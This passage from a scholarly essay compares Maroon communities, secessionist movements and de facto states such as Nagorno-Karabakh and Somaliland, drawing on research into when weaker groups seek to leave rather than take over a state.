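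San Basilio de Palenque in Colombia also dates from the seventeenth century, and descendants of its Maroons still live there (*palenque* was the Spanish colonies' word for a Maroon community). In Colombia, as elsewhere, colonists offered Maroons treaties that granted freedom and territory in exchange for peace and the return of runaways.

The Spanish offered the same kind of treaty to the *cimarrones* of Panama. Farther south, another Maroon society began with captives from several ships that ran aground on the coast of Esmeraldas, in present-day Ecuador, while sailing from Panama toward Peru in the early sixteenth century. Survivors escaped inland and allied with Indigenous peoples. They beat back Spanish expeditions, and in the 1580s their leaders traveled to Quito to make peace. In 1599 a Spanish official sent Philip III a portrait of one leader and his two sons to mark the negotiations.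 Runaways from farms and mines later joined the Maroons and founded free towns while slavery continued nearby.

| Community | Years of survival | Colonial response | Terms | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmares | About 100, from the late 1500s to 1694 | Attacks and peace offers, then destruction | None that most of its people accepted | Soldiers took its main base in 1694, and the last village fell in 1714 |
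| Cucaú | About 2, from 1678 | Negotiation, then destruction | Land, and freedom for those born in Palmares | Troops re-enslaved about half its people |
| Ndyuka | More than 266, with a treaty since 1760 | Negotiation, containment, enlistment | Autonomy and goods for peace and the return of runaways | Still exist |
| Saamaka | More than 300, with a treaty since 1762 | Negotiation, containment, enlistment | Much the same, with hostages | Still exist, without title to their land |
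| Matawai | More than 259, with a treaty since 1767 | Negotiation, containment | A peace treaty with the colony | Still exist |
| Aluku | More than 250 | Expulsion, with Ndyuka help | None during the wars | Lost in 1792, but still exist |
| San Lorenzo, Mexico | At war by 1608, a free town from 1630 | War, then negotiation | A town of their own | Gained official recognition |
| San Basilio, Colombia | More than 300 | Negotiation, as elsewhere in Colombia | The usual bargain | Still exists |

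### Why the famous cases mislead

Price lists seven societies as the most famous: Palmares, San Basilio, Esmeraldas, San Lorenzo, the Jamaican Maroons, the Saamaka and the Ndyuka. Of these, colonial forces entirely destroyed only Palmares, although the Jamaican Maroons also lost Trelawny Town. A reader who knew only this list would think that Maroons usually won a lasting peace.

The list leaves out most of the failures because communities that failed quickly were unlikely to become famous. Colonists wrote about Maroons mainly when they fought them, negotiated with them or paid them. Lara's database for Palmares holds about 4,400 documents. In Suriname, the treaties created records of the people who signed them, because postholders sent reports to the government for generations. A band that soldiers caught within a month might appear in one line of a militia report or not at all.

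A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 communities form, 10 last for generations, and soldiers destroy the other 90 within a year. If records survive for all 10 successes but only 5 of the failures, a historian will find 15 communities and conclude that two-thirds of them lasted, when only one in ten of the original 100 did.

Price's survey doesn't give the total number of settlements, so the real odds can't be worked out from it. His list of eleven places where colonists offered treaties doesn't solve this, because one colony could contain many communities and make peace with only a few. A count based on colonial archives would miss some successes as well as failures, because some communities left few records by hiding successfully, as people did in the Great Dismal Swamp.

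The treaties' effect on survival is also hard to judge, because colonists usually offered peace to Maroons they had failed to defeat. The groups that signed were therefore already unusually strong and might have lasted without a treaty. The Matawai, who numbered only about 300, are not a clear exception, because the Dutch had already come to terms with their much larger neighbors by the time they made peace with the Matawai in 1767.

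## How have states answered secession, and how long do breakaway enclaves last?

Secessionists leave better records than Maroons did, because a movement that wants other governments to recognize it has to announce itself. So researchers can count many of the failures as well as the successes.

Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, identified 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011. To count, a movement had to last at least a week, include at least 100 people, claim at least 100 square kilometers, have a flag and declare independence. The list includes colonies that sought independence, and it counts repeated attempts separately, so Lithuania appears three times.

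Secessionist movements have become much more common. Before 1945 fewer than nine were active in an average year, compared with 51 afterward and 55 in 2011. Fazal and Griffiths attribute the rise mainly to the greater benefits of independence. A small new state in the nineteenth century risked conquest by a larger one. Since 1945 conquest has been rare, and new states can join the United Nations and borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Movements have also lasted longer since 1945, about 13 years on average compared with eight or nine before.

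### How many movements succeed

In a draft of *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Griffiths and Wasser sorted 315 movements from 1900 to 2006 by the kind of territory they claimed. They called a movement violent if at least 25 people died in battle, and successful if it won full independence within a year of its peak. The totals below are calculated from the success rates in the draft.

| Territory claimed | Movements | Violent | Became independent |
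|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas colonies with a legal right to independence from 1960 | 58 | 5 | 58 (100%) |
| Other overseas territories | 54 | 13 | About 22 (41%) |
| Territory adjoining the rest of the state | 203 | 111 | About 35 (17%) |
| All | 315 | 129 (41%) | About 115 (37%) |

The overall success rate is misleading because half of the successes were colonies whose independence the United Nations had already endorsed. Movements in adjoining territory are a better guide to what happens when a state opposes secession. About one in six of these movements succeeded, and more than half were violent.

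Other counts differ somewhat. The political scientist Bridget Coggins listed 259 movements between 1931 and 2000. About 22 percent had some success and about two-thirds avoided armed conflict, according to InsideSources. Ryan Griffiths says in Syracuse University's *Secession in the US* (2025) that roughly half of secessionist efforts end in violence. The estimates cover different periods and may use different thresholds for violence, so a range of one-third to one-half is safer than any single figure for the share that turn violent.

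Even that range may be too high. According to *SDM 2.0*, a dataset on groups seeking self-determination, earlier collections overrepresented highly mobilized, violent movements. Quiet campaigns are easy to miss, as are groups that want autonomy without a flag or a declaration of independence. Most Maroon communities would not have qualified for these lists.

It is also unclear whether violence helps. Griffiths and Wasser found that 22 percent of peaceful movements in adjoining territory succeeded, compared with 14 percent of violent ones. But 14 of the peaceful successes came from the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, and without them the peaceful success rate falls to about 8 percent. In the published article, Griffiths and Wasser (2019) concluded that there was no evidence that violence helps a movement win independence. Every movement in adjoining territory that won had used institutions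 such as elections or legislatures, alone or with other methods.

Democracies fought secessionists less often than other governments did, but they hardly ever let them secede. Excluding states with only two parts, the draft lists 59 movements in democracies. Only two succeeded, Ireland's violently (dated to 1919) and Montenegro's peacefully in 2006.

### When governments let go

In *Age of Secession*, Griffiths (2016) treats the state a region wants to leave as the main obstacle to independence. That state can refuse the demand, send troops and ask other governments not to recognize the breakaway region. If it consents, other governments have little reason to object, and Griffiths (2017) says consent almost guarantees independence.

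States have had more reason to consent to secession since 1945. In an essay for E-IR's *The State of Secession in International Politics*, Griffiths explains that large territories matter less when conquest is rare and small countries can trade freely. Britain allowed Scotland to vote on independence in 2014, and the Scots voted to stay. The vote did not settle the matter, and Griffiths suggests that allowing a vote can strengthen a secessionist movement.

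A few constitutions provide a right to secede. Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, describes one such clause as a security guarantee for groups that the state had violently subjugated. A group that knows it can leave later has less reason to secede immediately. But these constitutions usually require a high level of popular support, and other constitutions make secession nearly impossible. Ukraine's requires a national referendum on any change to its territory, so voters elsewhere can keep a region from leaving.

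A government that lets one region go may worry that others will demand the same. Griffiths (2015), in *Between Dissolution and Blood*, argues that internal administrative lines can reduce this risk. A region with a unique legal status has a much better chance of seceding peacefully, because the government can let it go without conceding that ordinary provinces may follow. The same principle can apply to a whole category of regions. In 1991 the fifteen Soviet republics became independent states, but Russia refused to let Chechnya, a republic one administrative level lower, leave and invaded it in 1994.

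The danger that one secession will inspire another is smallest in a state with only two parts, because no third region is left to follow. Griffiths and Wasser list four movements in such states: those of Norway, Syria (then joined to Egypt), Slovakia and Flanders. All four avoided violence, and only Flanders has not become independent, mainly because the Flemish disagree among themselves about what they want.

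Norway had shared a king with Sweden since 1814 but had its own constitution, parliament and government. After a long quarrel over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad, its parliament declared the union dissolved on 7 June 1905. Sweden insisted on a referendum, in which 368,208 Norwegians voted to leave and 184 to stay. Both countries mobilized troops while they negotiated. They agreed to create a neutral zone, Norway agreed to dismantle some of its border forts, and Sweden recognized Norway's independence in October. Sweden lost little by letting Norway go, since Norway already governed itself in most matters, and the dismantled forts made Norway less of a threat.

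Czechoslovakia split because its leading Czech and Slovak politicians could not agree on how to run the federation after the 1992 elections. They agreed to end it on 1 January 1993 and held no referendum, although polls suggested that most people in both republics opposed a split. The border between the republics already existed, and the two governments divided most movable federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. Unlike Jamaica's planters, who depended on the people they enslaved, neither republic depended on the other's forced labor.

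### Fighting one group to deter others

The political scientist Barbara Walter offers the best-known explanation of why governments fight over territory that seems worth less than the war. In her account, a government that faces many potential secessionists fights the first to build a reputation for refusing, because giving in would teach the others that demands succeed.

Suppose that a government values each of its regions at 10 and would lose 25 by fighting a war to keep one. If only one region could ever leave, the government would do better to let it go. But if five more would follow, the government would eventually lose 60 by letting the first go, so it would do better to fight one war, provided that the war deterred the other five.

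*Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) tested this argument on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and the land that might later come into dispute was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face another. Walter's later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, added laboratory experiments on undergraduates and studies of Indonesia and the Philippines. Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from seceding, rather than to keep those two territories for their own sake.

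Erika Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, found no general tendency for territorial concessions to set off new separatist conflicts. Bormann and Savun replied with a narrower version of Walter's argument. They expect concessions to encourage other groups mainly when the government makes them after fighting and those groups have grievances of their own. A government that negotiates early may therefore encourage its other minorities less than one that gives in after losing a war.

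Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, objects that Walter and others looked only at conditions inside the state. He argues that governments fight mainly when secession would threaten their external security. A new state can build an army or ally with a rival, and it cannot credibly promise not to. This helps explain why the government of a country with many minorities may still tolerate a secessionist movement if the country faces no serious foreign threat.

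The two arguments are compatible. Jamaica's planters had both worries, and Cudjoe addressed both by promising to return runaways and fight invaders. Modern secessionists can rarely make a promise like the first, because they cannot stop another region from demanding independence.

### The Confederacy

The American Confederacy had almost none of the features that helped Norway. The eleven states that left the United States in 1860 and 1861 had the same legal status as the 23 that remained. If the government had accepted that they could leave at will, it could hardly have denied that right to any other state. Abraham Lincoln made this argument in his inaugural address of March 1861, warning that a seceding minority would set a precedent for a minority of its own to secede from it.

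Confederate leaders presented their aims as limited. In April 1861 their president, Jefferson Davis, told the Confederate Congress that "all we ask is to be let alone". Earlier that month his forces had bombarded Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbor. Lincoln responded by calling for 75,000 troops, and four more states then joined the seven that had already left. The war lasted four years, killed an estimated 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers, and destroyed the Confederacy.

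Lincoln had reasons to doubt that the Confederates wanted only to be left alone. They claimed Kentucky and Missouri, which had not left the Union, and invaded New Mexico. Their constitution protected slavery in any territory they might acquire. An independent Confederacy could also have become a hostile neighbor with European allies, as one would expect from Butt's argument.

Secession also did nothing for the roughly 3.5 million people enslaved in the Confederate states, whose owners left the Union mainly to keep them enslaved. Unlike the Maroons, who had fled slavery, the Confederates tried to take their slaves with them. Letting the Confederacy go in peace would have abandoned those people to its rule, so the case for letting a group leave depends partly on whom it will rule afterward.

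### The destruction of Canudos

Canudos, a religious settlement in northeastern Brazil, was much weaker than the Confederacy and had no ambition to conquer anyone. The lay preacher Antônio Conselheiro settled there with his followers in 1893, in the dry backlands of the state of Bahia. Some of them had been enslaved until Brazil abolished slavery in 1888. The army later counted about 5,200 houses, which led to an estimate of 25,000 residents, though some historians think far fewer people lived there.

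The people of Canudos grew food, raised goats and traded with nearby towns. But Conselheiro rejected the republic that had replaced Brazil's monarchy in 1889, and objected to its taxes and civil marriage. Landowners complained that their workers were leaving to join him. In 1895 a Church mission told the residents to disperse, and they refused.

The war began in 1896 with a dispute over timber. Conselheiro had paid for it to build a new church, but the supplier did not deliver it. A rumor spread that his followers would come to the town of Juazeiro and take the timber by force, and a judge there asked for protection. The state sent about 100 soldiers, and in November people from Canudos attacked them at Uauá, on the way to Canudos. The soldiers drove off the attackers but then withdrew.

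Two larger expeditions failed in early 1897. The second had about 1,300 men, and its commander, Colonel Antônio Moreira César, died of his wounds. Newspapers in Rio de Janeiro described Canudos as part of a plot to restore the monarchy, perhaps with foreign help. There was no good evidence of such a plot, but the republic was less than eight years old and had recently survived a civil war in the south and a naval revolt. A fourth expedition, which grew to many thousands of soldiers, besieged the settlement for months. Conselheiro died in September, and the last defenders were killed on 5 October 1897. The soldiers cut the throats of many prisoners and burned what remained of the settlement.

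Canudos denied that the republic was legitimate, but it did not threaten to conquer Brazil. Officials who expected a monarchist revolt readily treated this denial as an attempt at overthrow, much as Governor Balcarres in 1795 had wrongly suspected Trelawny Town of siding with the French.

Canudos's victories also made the Brazilian government less willing to negotiate, whereas repeated failures against the Maroons had persuaded colonial Jamaica to do so in the 1730s. Each defeat damaged the army's prestige and made Canudos look more dangerous, and the government could bring in more troops from the rest of a very large country. Unlike Cudjoe, Conselheiro had little to offer in exchange for peace, because the republic wanted his followers to go home and obey it, which would have ended the community.

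### Recognition by powerful states

A movement that holds its territory may still fail to become a state. In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) argues that earlier explanations focused too much on events inside the country. A new state also needs existing states to accept it, most importantly the great powers, which tend to recognize new states whose independence serves their own interests. A strong claim or effective government is therefore not enough.

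When Panama declared independence from Colombia in November 1903, the United States wanted to build a canal there. American warships kept Colombia from landing more troops, and Washington recognized the new state within three days. During the American Civil War, Confederate leaders hoped that Britain and France would recognize the Confederacy because both needed Southern cotton, but both stayed neutral and never recognized it.

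Secessionists can therefore bargain with their own government, as the Scots have done, or try to bring in outsiders who will pressure or bypass it. Griffiths calls the second strategy an "end run" and gives Kosovo as an example. Its declaration of independence from Serbia in 2008 won recognition from the United States and most of the European Union, but Serbia and Russia still reject it.

### How long de facto states last

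Many breakaway territories are neither defeated nor recognized, and become de facto states. Adrian Florea, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, compiled a dataset of these enclaves from 1945 to 2011. To qualify, an enclave had to seek some degree of separation, control territory with a permanent population, provide at least basic government and last at least 24 months. The 24-month minimum excludes enclaves that failed sooner, so the dataset makes breakaway territories look more durable than they are.

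A 2019 PONARS Eurasia memo, building mostly on Florea's work, counted 25 surviving de facto states and more than ten that had disappeared since 1945. Most had therefore survived, but some of these were still young and could disappear later. In *De Facto States*, Florea (2017) distinguishes four outcomes: an enclave can persist, lose a war, rejoin the parent state through a peace agreement or, most rarely, become a recognized state.

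| Enclave and parent state | Period of self-rule | Main outside support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katanga, Congo | 1960–1963 | Belgium, especially at first | United Nations troops ended the secession |
| Biafra, Nigeria | 1967–1970 | Recognition by five states and some French arms | Nigeria's army reconquered it |
| Northern Cyprus, Cyprus | Since 1974 | Turkey | Persists, and only Turkey recognizes it |
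| Eritrea, Ethiopia | 1991–1993 | A new Ethiopian government that consented | Became a recognized state |
| Somaliland, Somalia | Since 1991 | Little for most of its history | Persists, with recognition from Israel since 2025 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan | 1991–2023 | Armenia | Azerbaijan reconquered it |
| Northeastern Syria, Syria | 2012–2026 | The United States | Dissolved by agreement after losing most of its territory |

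Florea found that four factors explained much of the difference between outcomes: military help from outside, how well the separatists governed, how divided they were, and how many people in the parent state's government could block a decision. Outside military help can deter the parent state from attacking. Turkish troops have protected Northern Cyprus for more than fifty years, and Russian troops have remained in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, since the early 1990s.

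A stalemate can preserve an enclave too, because neither side has to give up its claim. The parent state avoids another war without recognizing the secession, and the enclave governs itself in the meantime. But a stalemate depends on the balance of military power, which can change without any agreement.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Soviet Azerbaijan, declared independence in 1991. By the 1994 ceasefire, its forces and Armenia's had won the war against Azerbaijan, occupied seven surrounding districts and driven out hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis. The districts gave the enclave a buffer and a land connection to Armenia, but their occupation gave Azerbaijan another strong reason to fight again. No member of the United Nations, including Armenia, recognized the enclave.

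Azerbaijan grew much richer than Armenia from oil and gas and spent heavily on its army. In 2020, with Turkish support and modern drones, it won a six-week war and recovered the surrounding districts and part of Nagorno-Karabakh. The enclave then depended on about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers to prevent another defeat.

Their protection did not last. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that December Azerbaijanis blocked the only road to Armenia. Food, fuel and medicine ran short over the next nine months. Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September 2023, and the enclave's leaders surrendered within a day. Neither Armenia nor the Russian peacekeepers fought to save it. Almost all of its Armenians, more than 100,000 people, fled to Armenia, and the enclave's government dissolved itself.

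Nagorno-Karabakh governed itself for 32 years before it fell in 2023, so its long survival was a poor guide to its safety. Its leaders were in their strongest position in the years after 1994, when they could have offered to return the occupied districts in exchange for a settlement. Azerbaijan might still have broken the deal once it grew stronger, but by 2023 the enclave had almost nothing left to bargain with.

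### Northeastern Syria

The Kurdish-led administration in northeastern Syria sought autonomy within Syria rather than a separate state. Kurdish forces took control of parts of the north in 2012, when the Syrian government withdrew troops during the civil war. From 2015 they led the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which the United States armed and supported against the Islamic State group.

The SDF lost much of its leverage after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In March 2025 its commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to merge the region's civil and military institutions into the state. The two sides disagreed over how much autonomy the Kurdish authorities would keep and how their fighters would join the army. In January 2026 government forces advanced into SDF territory. Under a ceasefire on 18 January, the SDF withdrew east of the Euphrates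 and gave up Raqqa and Deir al-Zour provinces, according to Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026). The government later took over the main oil fields and Qamishli airport.

On 25 August 2026 Abdi announced in Damascus that the SDF and the Autonomous Administration had dissolved. *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF is dissolved as fighters join state forces* (Abdalla, 2026) also reports the SDF's dissolution. In his announcement Abdi asked for a right to education in Kurdish, which suggests that the two sides had not settled that question.

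*How far has the Kurdish-led group's integration into Syrian state gone?* (Sheikh Ali and Lin, 2026) quotes a Syrian researcher who says that the United States increasingly favored stability and stronger state institutions. Turkey, an American ally, had long opposed the SDF because Turkey saw ties between the group's main Kurdish component and the PKK, a Kurdish armed movement it had outlawed. The United States had needed the SDF to fight the Islamic State, but it had never promised to defend Kurdish autonomy against the Syrian government.

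The agreements gave SDF fighters places in the Syrian army, and the region's Kurds did not flee en masse as the Armenians had from Nagorno-Karabakh. On 5 September a Syrian official said integration was nearing completion, according to Arab News' *Integration process following SDF dissolution is moving toward completion* (2026). Sheikh Ali and Lin found that analysts disagreed sharply about how much had been achieved. Having given up their separate army and most of their sources of income, the Kurds now depend heavily on the government to honour the agreements.

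### Somaliland

Somaliland has lasted since 1991 without a patron's army to protect it. It was a British protectorate that became independent in June 1960 and joined the former Italian Somalia five days later. When Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, Somaliland's leaders declared independence within the old colonial borders. They built their own police, army, currency and elected government.

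Somalia's weakness helps explain Somaliland's survival. The Somali government has spent most of the time since 1991 fighting for control of its capital and countryside, and has been unable to retake the north. It still refuses to consent to secession, and the African Union has not recognized Somaliland. Fazal and Griffiths point out that Somalia had disintegrated far more completely than the Soviet Union, whose republics gained recognition almost at once.

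On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first member of the United Nations to recognize Somaliland. In June 2026 President Abdirahman Mohamed Abdullahi went to Jerusalem on what he called the first state visit by a president of Somaliland, according to allAfrica's *Somaliland President Makes 'Historic' Visit to Israel* (2026). Israel was still the only member state to recognize Somaliland, according to allAfrica's *Somaliland President Arrives in Israel, Opening New Chapter in Relations* (2026). Israel has a strategic interest in the relationship, as one would expect from Coggins's account, because Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, where the Houthi movement has launched missiles at Israel.

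Recognition by one distant country does not remove Somalia's objection, guarantee that anyone would defend Somaliland, or settle who belongs to the new state. Somaliland's leaders had claimed the right to leave Somalia, but they sent troops against people in the east who wanted to leave Somaliland and remain part of Somalia. In 2023, after months of fighting, clan forces there drove Somaliland's army out of the area around the town of Las Anod.

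## When does a weaker group try to leave, and when does it try to take over?

Somaliland's leaders probably have no wish to rule in Mogadishu. Somaliland has never tried to conquer the rest of Somalia, but this is weak evidence of what its leaders want, because it has never had an army capable of doing so. Similarly, Cudjoe's Maroons left Jamaica's plantations standing, but they could not have destroyed them all.

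A group's wishes are hard to infer from its behavior. Suppose that two groups each value independence at 30. The first values ruling the whole country at 100, and the second at only 20 because governing hostile strangers is a burden. Each has a 40 percent chance of breaking away and a 5 percent chance of seizing the capital. Trying to leave is worth 12 on average to either group, while trying to seize power is worth 5 to the first and 1 to the second, so both try to leave.

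Now suppose both groups grow stronger, and their chances rise to 80 percent for breaking away and 50 percent for seizing the capital. The first group now does better by seizing power (50 against 24), but the second still does better by leaving (24 against 10), a difference nobody could have seen while they were weak.

### Strength and the aims of rebels

In *Relative Capability and Rebel Objective in Civil War*, Buhaug (2006) argued that rebels choose their aims according to their strength relative to the state. In a country with a capable government and a strong economy, almost any opposition group will be weaker than the state, so it will see secession as its best hope. Poor, unstable governments are easier to topple and should attract coups and revolutions. Size also affects the choice, because a large, diverse country has remote regions that a group might hope to hold, while a small one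 has little territory to break off and its capital is easier to reach.

Buhaug tested these expectations on conflicts from 1946 to 1999, estimating the risks of wars over territory and wars over the government separately. Earlier studies had found civil war most likely in regimes that were neither fully democratic nor fully authoritarian. Buhaug found this pattern only in wars over the government. The risk of wars over territory rose almost steadily with the level of democracy. This fits his argument if democratic governments are hard to overthrow, but democracies also give minorities more freedom to organize, which could produce the same result.

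The test is also indirect because it uses a country's wealth, size and type of regime, which only suggest how strong its rebels are. Buhaug compared different conflicts across places, so his results cannot establish what one group would do as it grew.

Location may matter as much as strength. Buhaug's doctoral thesis, *The Geography of Armed Civil Conflict* (2005), found that distance from the capital strongly affected which kind of war broke out, and that remote groups were more likely to favor secession. In *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001*, Buhaug and Rød (2006) divided Africa into squares 100 kilometers across and found territorial conflict more likely in thinly populated areas near a border and far from the capital. These areas tended not to have much rough terrain, which is surprising given how much mountains helped the Maroons.

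Paine (2022), in *Strategic Civil War Aims and the Resource Curse*, notes that oil-rich countries have fewer wars for the capital, while oil-rich regions have more separatist wars. One plausible reason is that oil pays for the government's army and gives the producing region something worth keeping for itself. This pattern complicates the argument about weak states, because Buhaug expected governments that depend on natural resources to attract attempts at overthrow.

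In *Separatism as a Bargaining Posture*, Jenne, Saideman and Lowe (2007) coded the demands of minorities around the world in three five-year periods between 1985 and 2000, and found that stronger groups made more extreme demands, up to secession. Groups were more likely to make such demands if they had once been autonomous, lived close together or had military support from abroad. This is compatible with Buhaug's association of secession with weakness, because Buhaug compared secession with taking over the state, while Jenne and colleagues compared it with smaller demands, such as affirmative action. A very weak minority may ask only for fairer treatment, a stronger one may try to leave, and one with a real chance of taking the capital may try that instead.

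Rebels who want only to leave also have better prospects, at least if they will settle for autonomy. Fearon and Laitin found in *Civil War Termination* that rebels fighting for control of the government had taken power in one in four wars since 1955. Separatists gained more regional autonomy in a larger share of their wars.

None of these studies follows groups closely enough to see whether their aims change. *Rebel Rivalry and the Strategic Nature of Rebel Group Ideology and Demands* (Tokdemir, Sedashov and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It uses the manifestos and statements of 346 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2008 to sort their demands into five levels: policy concessions, autonomy, independence, a new regime, and changes to the global order. At least one group changed its demands in only 48 of the 717 country-years analyzed, or about 7 percent.

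Competition made changes more likely. Each additional rebel group in a country raised the odds of a change by 20 to 32 percent, depending on the model. The total size of the rebel forces had no significant effect. This is limited evidence against the idea that rebels escalate their demands whenever they grow, because Tokdemir and colleagues counted moves toward moderation along with moves toward extremism, and a country's total number of rebels can rise while a particular group shrinks. They also acknowledge that they may have missed changes that groups did not announce.

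### From escape to the overthrow of slavery

Historians have asked a similar question about slave revolts, but many have looked to ideas for the answer. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, Genovese (1979) argued that the aims of revolts changed decisively at the end of the eighteenth century. Before then, rebels and Maroons mostly tried to escape slavery and rebuild a way of life they thought of as African. Afterward, rebels increasingly tried to abolish slavery and win Black people a place among modern nations. Genovese saw the revolution in Saint-Domingue, which became Haiti, as the turning point, and connected the change to the ideas of liberty and equality behind the American and French revolutions. He acknowledged that some earlier revolts hinted at the new aims and some later ones kept the old.

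Genovese supports his account of the Maroons' limited aims with a speech from Suriname. During peace talks in 1757, a rebel leader told the governor's envoy that the planters should stop leaving their slaves to drunken overseers, whose cruelty drove people into the woods. Genovese takes this to mean that the leader cared about the slaves but was willing to leave slavery in place. But the speech comes from a European soldier's later account, and a leader negotiating peace with a slave colony was unlikely to demand that it end slavery.

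Much of Genovese's own evidence also fits the explanation that a group's strength shaped its choice. By his account, revolts were more likely where enslaved people greatly outnumbered whites, lived together on large estates and faced divided rulers. In the southern United States, where whites were a majority in most places and had the support of the federal army, enslaved people mostly judged revolt suicidal. He points out that Maroon leaders could retreat, survive a defeat and learn from it, while the leaders of a plantation revolt usually had only one chance, with followers who had never fought together. People who hated slavery equally could therefore have chosen escape in one place and revolution in another.

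The political theorist Cedric Robinson objected to Genovese's distinction. According to Bruno's *Transforming Rebellion into Revolution* (2021), Robinson's *Black Marxism* (1983) treats marronage as already revolutionary because Maroons built an alternative to the system that had enslaved them. Robinson saw this tradition as distinctly Black and thought it did not need European revolutions to give it a political purpose. Bruno thinks both men were too anxious to turn rebellion into revolution, and asks what is wrong with "mere" rebellion. Robinson's argument is a good reason not to treat escape as a lesser or more timid form of politics. But a community can reject slavery completely and still have no plan to end it elsewhere, as is clear from the Jamaican Maroons' treaties.

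Tacky's Revolt of 1760, which the Maroons helped put down, is an awkward case for Genovese because it came three decades before the revolution in Saint-Domingue. The planter Edward Long claimed that the rebels meant to kill the whites, divide Jamaica into small African-style principalities and enslave any Black people who refused to join them. Long had good reason to make the rebels sound terrifying, and they left almost no testimony. In *Tacky's Revolt* (2020), the historian Vincent Brown therefore infers their strategy partly from where they fought and moved. He treats the revolt as a well-planned war, fought in part by people who had gained military experience in West Africa, and connects it to wars there and to the Seven Years' War between Britain and France.

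If Brown is right about the planning, rebels could think of taking territory from the planters well before the age of revolutions, though they did not necessarily want to abolish slavery everywhere. Genovese's contrast between escape and revolution leaves out the possibility of overthrowing the slaveholders while keeping some form of slavery.

Stronger groups did not always demand everything, either. In 1763 enslaved rebels took control of most of Berbice, a small Dutch colony next to Suriname. Their leader, Coffij, proposed to the governor that the Dutch keep the lower part of the colony and his people live upriver in freedom. He was even willing to let the Dutch keep enslaving the people they still held. The governor stalled until reinforcements came, and the Dutch crushed the rebellion. Coffij may have wanted only a refuge, or he may have expected those reinforcements and asked for what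 he thought he could hold.

### Haiti and the role of marronage

Leaders of the revolution in Saint-Domingue also made limited offers at first. In August 1791 enslaved people on the colony's northern plain rose and burned hundreds of plantations. By December two of their leaders, Jean-François and Biassou, were offering to send most of their followers back to work in return for an amnesty, better treatment and freedom for a few hundred officers, a number they later cut to several dozen. The colonial assembly refused to bargain. Many of their followers opposed going back, so the offer may have fallen well short of what most rebels wanted.

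The rebels' position improved when France went to war with Britain and Spain in 1793. Spain armed the rebels, and French officials in the colony abolished slavery that year, partly to win them over. The government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, who had helped negotiate the offer of 1791, changed sides from Spain to France and controlled the whole colony within a few years. Genovese describes him playing the European powers against one another while he built his own army. In 1802 Napoleon sent troops to regain control. Once it became clear that France meant to restore slavery, most of the Black generals united against the French, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

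Historians disagree about how much Saint-Domingue's Maroons contributed to the Haitian Revolution. The Haitian historian Jean Fouchard argued that generations of marronage prepared the way for it. Supporters of this view point to François Mackandal, a runaway whom the French executed in 1758 for allegedly organizing a campaign of poisonings. David Geggus is more doubtful. The best-known leaders of 1791 had mostly held trusted positions on plantations, such as coachman or driver, and the colony's most important Maroon band had made peace in 1785. Flight may even have reduced the pressure for revolt by giving the boldest people another way out. Carolyn Fick is closer to Fouchard. She stresses that runaways and people who slipped away for short periods connected the plantations, so marronage could have contributed to the rising even if Maroon bands did not lead it.

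During the revolution, some Maroons fought for their own independence against both sides. Genovese says they sometimes joined whites against Toussaint and welcomed Napoleon's army, and he concludes that they wanted to protect their autonomy "against any centralizing power, white or black". This is perhaps the best evidence that some Maroons valued autonomy for its own sake, since the power they resisted had abolished slavery. But Toussaint forced former slaves to keep working on plantations, so the Maroons also had practical reasons to resist him. Other independent bands fought Napoleon's troops while many of Toussaint's generals were still serving with the French.

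After Haiti defeated the French, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists in 1804. His 1805 constitution promised not to conquer or disturb foreign colonies, and Haiti never tried to invade Jamaica. But that same year it invaded neighboring Santo Domingo, where French troops still held out, and it later ruled the territory from 1822 to 1844. Haitian leaders feared that France could use Santo Domingo as a base, and they ended slavery there, but they also imposed foreign rule on a neighbor after fighting to escape it themselves.

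### What groups did after they grew strong

The United States is the clearest case of a seceding state that outgrew its former ruler. Britain recognized its independence in 1783, and by the 1870s its economy was larger than Britain's. The Americans wanted more than to be left alone, and their armies invaded Canada in 1775 and 1812. But they never tried to rule Britain, and they settled later disputes over Oregon and damage to American shipping by negotiation and arbitration. For most of that time, an ocean and the world's strongest navy protected Britain, and Americans gained far more from trading with Britain than they could have by conquering it.

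Native nations, whose land the Americans wanted, fared much worse. In 1763 Britain had tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains, and this attempt became one of the colonists' grievances. When Britain and the United States made peace in 1783, they gave the United States a claim to territory as far as the Mississippi without consulting the people who lived there. In 1787 Congress promised that Native lands "shall never be taken from them without their consent". In 1791 an alliance of Native nations destroyed an American army in what is now Ohio, killing more than 600 soldiers.

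The promise meant less as the United States grew stronger. In 1830 Congress passed a law to move eastern Native nations beyond the Mississippi. In 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee from their homes, and thousands died. Settlers had wanted western land since before independence, so the country's growth seems mainly to have made them more able to take it.

Two allied movements that defeated Ethiopia's military government took opposite paths after they won. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which had fought for independence, captured Eritrea's capital in 1991, and some of its troops helped take Ethiopia's capital, Addis Ababa. It then left, and Eritreans voted for independence in 1993. The Tigray People's Liberation Front stayed in Addis Ababa and led the new government. *The Origins of the Tigray People's Liberation Front* (Berhe, 2004) describes how this movement grew out of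 one region's grievances and came to dominate the whole country.

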